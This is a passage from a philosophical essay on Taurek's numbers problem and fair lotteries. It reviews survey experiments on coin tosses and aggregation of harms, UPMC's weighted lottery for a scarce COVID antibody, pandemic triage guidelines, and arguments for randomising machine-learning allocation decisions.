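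Kneer and Viehoff's *Partial Aggregation* (2025) describes a version with 109 participants. Sally is in the jungle with one dose of antidote. King cobras have bitten Ms Smith, who is down the left-hand path, and Ms Jones, who is down the right-hand one. Mr Jones has a mild headache that will pass in half an hour, and Sally has an aspirin. Participants said whether Sally should save Ms Smith, should save Ms Jones and cure the headache, or should toss a coin. Other participants were told that Mr Jones had instead caught a disease that would give him a mild headache about once a week unless Sally treated it immediately.

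When the headache was brief, 55 per cent chose the coin toss. When it was weekly, only 22 per cent did, and 67 per cent wanted Sally to save Ms Jones and treat her husband.

*Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* (2026), a conference paper, reports a similar experiment with 309 people and two new cases. In one, which 323 people read, a shift leader has a single ambulance for two accidents. Each driver will become paraplegic without prompt treatment, and one accident also involves a lesser injury. In the other, which 207 people read, somebody must choose at which of two buildings to shoot down a terrorist's drone. Five civilians will die either way, but one building has something special about it.

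| Main harm on each side | Additional gain on one side | Share choosing the coin |
|---|---|---|
| One death (109 people) | Curing a brief headache | 55% |
| One death (109 people) | Preventing a weekly headache | 22% |
| One death (309 people) | Curing a brief headache | 65% |
| One death (309 people) | Preventing a weekly headache | 37% |
| One case of paraplegia | Treating someone else's bruised ankle | about 50% |
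| One case of paraplegia | Saving someone else's finger | about 33% |
| Five deaths | Saving a beautiful garden | 54% |
| Five deaths | Saving a landmark building | 18% |

A coin toss has an even chance of losing the additional gain, so the expected loss is half of that gain. For a fair draw, most people seem willing to accept an expected loss equal to half a brief headache, but not half of a lifetime of weekly ones. Even the larger of these losses is much smaller than the half a life that philosophers usually discuss. The majority in these experiments appear to value one person's half chance of being saved less than someone else's relief from a minor chronic complaint.

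The results also fit poorly with Bourguignon and Mossé's test, because it is hard to believe that a weekly mild headache could compete with a 50% chance of survival. People who base their choice on the headache are either using a lower threshold or weighing the two considerations as Lang and Lawlor recommend.

In another version of the ambulance case, the driver who may become paraplegic may also lose a finger. Nearly everyone sent the ambulance to that driver, compared with about 60 per cent when the finger belonged to someone else. This is a little like Taurek's view that a loss matters more when one person has to bear all of it. But Taurek would not let the second person's finger influence where the ambulance goes, whereas most participants let it decide.

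In the drone case, more than 91 per cent of participants said that the two groups of civilians had equally strong claims, but most of those who read about the landmark refused to toss a coin. They were apparently not treating one group as less important. Broome's theory allows for this, because saving a landmark can be a reason to act even though we don't owe it to any of the people in danger.

### Do people add up claims?

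Other experiments test whether people think many small harms can outweigh a large one. In *Partial Aggregation*, Kneer and Viehoff asked 77 Americans to imagine a hospital that can afford only one new operating room. The hospital could use it to save ten patients each quarter from fatal appendicitis, or to treat a larger number with a less serious condition. Participants said how many patients would make the second option better, or that no number would.

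For a ganglion cyst, a pea-sized bump that causes mild pain about once a month, 94 per cent said that no number would be enough. For a benign growth that causes constant and often severe headaches, 68 per cent said so. Across all six pairs of conditions, 58 per cent of participants gave this answer in some comparisons but not in others, a pattern Pummer calls limited addition. Another 39 per cent gave it every time, and 3 per cent never did.

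In *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) asked 389 people in the United Kingdom to advise a health service on whether to cure 100 people of a fatal disease or 100 others of a less severe condition, either paraplegia or a nail disease. Participants could also give the two programmes equal priority. Those who chose the fatal disease then said how large the other group would have to be for the programmes to be equally worth funding.

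If we allow people to give equal priority to conditions they regard as close in severity, 33 per cent of the answers fitted limited addition, 12 per cent fitted unlimited addition, and 12 per cent fitted the view that the worst-off always come first. The remaining 44 per cent fitted none of these views, mostly because people did not prioritise the more severe condition even when the groups were the same size.

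About 20 per cent of participants gave curing paraplegia and preventing death equal priority, although they thought death much worse, and another 6 per cent put curing paraplegia first. Luptakova and Voorhoeve think Taurek's view might explain some of these answers. If a bystander may save one stranger's arm rather than another's life, a health service might be free to choose between curing paraplegia and preventing death.

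I doubt that many of these people were following Taurek. Some people say "equal priority" because they dislike having to choose. In an American study that Luptakova and Voorhoeve describe, between 21 and 32 per cent of people gave such answers, depending on whether they imagined making the decision or only evaluating it. Only 12 per cent did so when reminded that the other group would go untreated. The British survey included questions about larger groups only for participants who had put the fatal disease first, so it didn't test whether the numbers mattered to the people who might have agreed with Taurek.

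In another experiment relevant to the argument about the arm, Kneer and Viehoff asked 138 people whether a hospital should treat one patient with a life-threatening head injury or a very large number of workers with severed fingers. About two thirds said it should save the life, however many fingers were at stake. Kneer and Viehoff then asked the same people what they would be obliged to sacrifice to rescue a stranger from a burning building. Of those who had put the life above any number of fingers, 41 per cent thought they were not obliged to lose even one finger of their own.

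These participants think that I may keep my finger and that the hospital should save the life. Taurek has to reject that combination, but Parfit defends it. The participants reached it without being told about agent-relative permissions. The example isn't a perfect test, since Taurek could say that the head of a hospital has duties that a private bystander lacks.

### How many people would toss Taurek's coin?

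None of these experiments lets participants choose between saving one person and saving several others from the same harm, with a coin toss or a weighted lottery as an option. In Thomas and colleagues' lottery, 500 nurses are always vaccinated. Kneer and Viehoff's participants can toss a coin only to decide between one life and another. Luptakova and Voorhoeve expressly rule out lotteries. Kneer and Viehoff define a "pure" conflict as one in which the groups differ only in size, but in the cases they study the harms differ too.

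Kelman and Kreps, in *Playing with Trolleys*, report that their subjects reject Taurek's claim about the number of victims. But Kelman and Kreps use trolley problems, in which someone can save several people only by killing one, and ask whether this is permissible. Foot distinguished such cases from the drug case because they involve killing. Subjects who judge that we may act for the sake of the many also don't contradict Taurek, because he thinks a rescuer may save the five.

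Anyone who would toss a coin between saving one person and saving two should also toss it when the only additional gain is preventing a weekly headache or saving a finger. About 22 to 37 per cent of participants chose the coin in those cases, so, as a rough estimate, the share who would toss it between one life and two is probably no higher. It could be much lower, since some of those who ignored a headache or a finger would surely not ignore a death.

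Weighted lotteries are unlikely to be much more popular in small cases. A proportional lottery between David and the five would save, on average, two thirds of a life less than saving the five outright. People who would not give up half the value of preventing a weekly headache to give someone a half chance are unlikely to give up two thirds of a life to give David a one-sixth chance.

This reasoning has two limits. First, the experiments ask what the decision-maker *should* do and do not let people answer that either choice is acceptable, so a simple Taurekian could have chosen any of the answers. Second, the coin in these cases gives a chance to only one person or a few. Lawlor's case for a toss between two huge groups depends on giving a chance to a great many, and someone who would choose between Ms Smith and Ms Jones on the basis of a headache might agree with Lawlor about the huge groups.

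### A lottery for a scarce drug

Hospitals have seldom used lotteries. Thomas and colleagues mention that Oregon once used a lottery to allocate places in Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. During the pandemic, UPMC, a health system with 35 hospitals that mostly serves Pennsylvania, used a lottery to allocate an antibody drug that helped protect people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccines.

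McCreary, Essien and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody*, describe UPMC's lottery. In December 2021 UPMC learned that it would receive 450 doses. More than 200,000 of its patients might have qualified, so a committee of clinicians and community representatives limited the first draw to the 10,834 with the most severely weakened immune systems. The committee decided against first come, first served and against relying on doctors' referrals because it thought both would probably widen existing health gaps.

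People from the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods had two entries in the draw, and everyone else had one. The committee identified these neighbourhoods with an index of education, employment, housing and poverty. It justified the second entry on the grounds that people there were more likely to catch the virus and pass it on, because of crowded housing and jobs they could not do from home, and more likely to belong to groups with high death rates. State guidelines did not allow the committee to consider race directly.

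There were 12,634 entries in all, including two each for 1,800 people. Someone with one entry had a chance of about 3.6 per cent, and someone with two had about 7 per cent. In an equal lottery, everyone would have had about 4.2 per cent. People from disadvantaged neighbourhoods won 131 of the 450 doses, or 29 per cent. In computer simulations of an equal lottery, they won 17 per cent.

Only 125 of the winners received the drug. Of the rest, 181 declined it, 86 did not answer repeated phone calls, 46 turned out to be ineligible, and 12 never got the injection for other reasons. Winners from disadvantaged neighbourhoods were as likely to receive it as other winners, but only 3 of the 41 Black winners did, compared with 118 of the 402 White winners. The weights changed people's chances much as the committee intended, but a better chance of an offer did not always lead to treatment.

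New doses arrived about every two weeks, and UPMC repeated the draw until it had offered a dose to everyone in the first group. It ended the lottery in February 2022. For this group, the draw decided only who waited longest, which may make it easier to accept than a lottery that decides who drowns.

McCreary and colleagues call this a weighted lottery, but it has little in common with Kamm's or Timmermann's, in which David has a poor chance only because he is alone. A UPMC patient's chance depended on where they lived, one patient's win did not get anyone else a dose, and there would be 450 winners whatever the result. The lottery therefore provides no evidence about whether a group's size should affect its chances.

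The weights are closer to Broome's idea that chances should follow the strength of people's claims, though they do not match it exactly. A higher risk of infection gives a patient a stronger claim to protection, but Broome would not count the benefit to the patient's neighbours as part of that claim.

### Lotteries in the pandemic guidelines

In *Systemising triage*, Meier (2022) compared 13 national guidelines on whom to admit to intensive care when there are too few beds. Only the Canadian guideline recommends a lottery, and only for patients with similar prognoses. The Swiss guideline advises against lotteries. The British and Spanish guidelines endorse first come, first served, which favours people who live near a hospital or can get to one easily.

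American advice was somewhat more favorable to lotteries. Thomas and colleagues report that a widely cited article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* recommended random allocation among patients with similar prognoses and preferred it to first come, first served. The US National Academy of Sciences advised that "the principle of equal concern can support random selection" if there was not enough vaccine for everyone in a priority group. Taurek also appealed to equal concern, but the Academy applied it only after deciding which groups should come first.

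Many of the guidelines that Meier studied aim to save as many lives as possible. In intensive care this usually means comparing two people and giving the bed to whoever is more likely to survive. A document from the Italian society of anaesthesia and intensive care comes closer to Foot's drug case. The society warned that an age limit for admission might become necessary, partly because frail elderly patients tend to need a bed for longer. A patient who needs a bed for five weeks, when five others need it for one week each, is in David's position. The society proposed restricting admission rather than holding a draw.

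Meier also quotes a group of bioethicists who write, "Other things being equal, we should always save five lives rather than one," though they add that other things are rarely equal. This is a sign of how little Taurek has influenced medical ethics, where people argue about which lives to count as equal but seldom about whether the number of lives should matter.

Meier discusses the objection that a lottery cannot make up for disadvantages people already have. Under the Austrian guideline, for instance, disadvantaged patients should receive additional care so that they have an equal chance. This is a fair criticism of lotteries with equal odds, but a lottery can help some people more than others and still leave everyone with a chance, as UPMC's did with its second entry.

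### Scores and cut-offs

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that organisations should use lotteries when they rely on software to choose between people. Starting from Broome's theory, they would draw the winners one at a time, giving each remaining person a chance equal to their share of the remaining claims. People with stronger claims would have better chances, but even those with weak claims would have some chance. They also argue that the software's scores are uncertain, and that if many employers use the same software, the same applicants may be rejected everywhere. Their rule calls for a lottery even when claims are very unequal, whereas Broome thinks a lottery is hardly worth holding in such cases.

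Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, criticises decision thresholds, which turn a score into a yes or a no. An applicant just below the threshold gets nothing, despite having almost the same claim as someone just above it. Vredenburgh argues that a lottery is sometimes fairer, even when claims are not exactly equal. Part of the argument is that a person's claim to a loan or a job is against banks or employers as a group, and a standard threshold can exclude the same person from all of them. That is a good reason for some randomness in lending and hiring, but it does not apply to David, who has one rescuer and needs the drug only once.
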